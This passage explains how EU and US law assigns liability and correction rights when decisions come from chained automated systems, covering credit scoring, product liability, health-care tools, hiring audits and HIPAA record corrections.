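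European data-protection law restricts important decisions made solely by machine, and this restriction can already apply to an upstream stage. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German company SCHUFA that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A supplier therefore can't always avoid responsibility by arguing that the lender makes the final decision.

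New EU rules on liability for defective products cover software sold after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, including the maker of a faulty component. The rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis might therefore have a claim, but a person wrongly refused a loan would have to claim under another law.

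In the United States, a 2024 federal health rule prohibits hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A speech recogniser has no such input, and the government's explanation of the rule leaves out automated medical coding. In the clinic example, this second duty might therefore not cover the first and third models.

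New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but the audits compare only the tool's selection rates or scores and don't follow applicants through later interviews. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years and treat some suppliers as the employer's agents. Voluntary federal guidance from the standards agency NIST asks organisations to map the risks of every component, including components from other companies.

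When the parts of a chained system come from different American suppliers, liability depends on the applicable law, the contracts, and what each company did. The organisation that makes the final decision is usually the easiest to sue. *Mobley v. Workday* may clarify when a supplier shares liability. The person harmed may still have to show which part of the chain caused the result.

Two older American laws do provide for corrections along a chain. A lender, employer or landlord that rejects someone because of a consumer report must name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then dispute an error, and the company must usually investigate within 30 days. Under the health-privacy law HIPAA, the patient with the bad knee can ask the clinic to correct her note, but only if she finds out that the sentence is missing. If the clinic agrees, it must make reasonable efforts to inform anyone,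 including the insurer, who it knows has the faulty record and may rely on it to her disadvantage.
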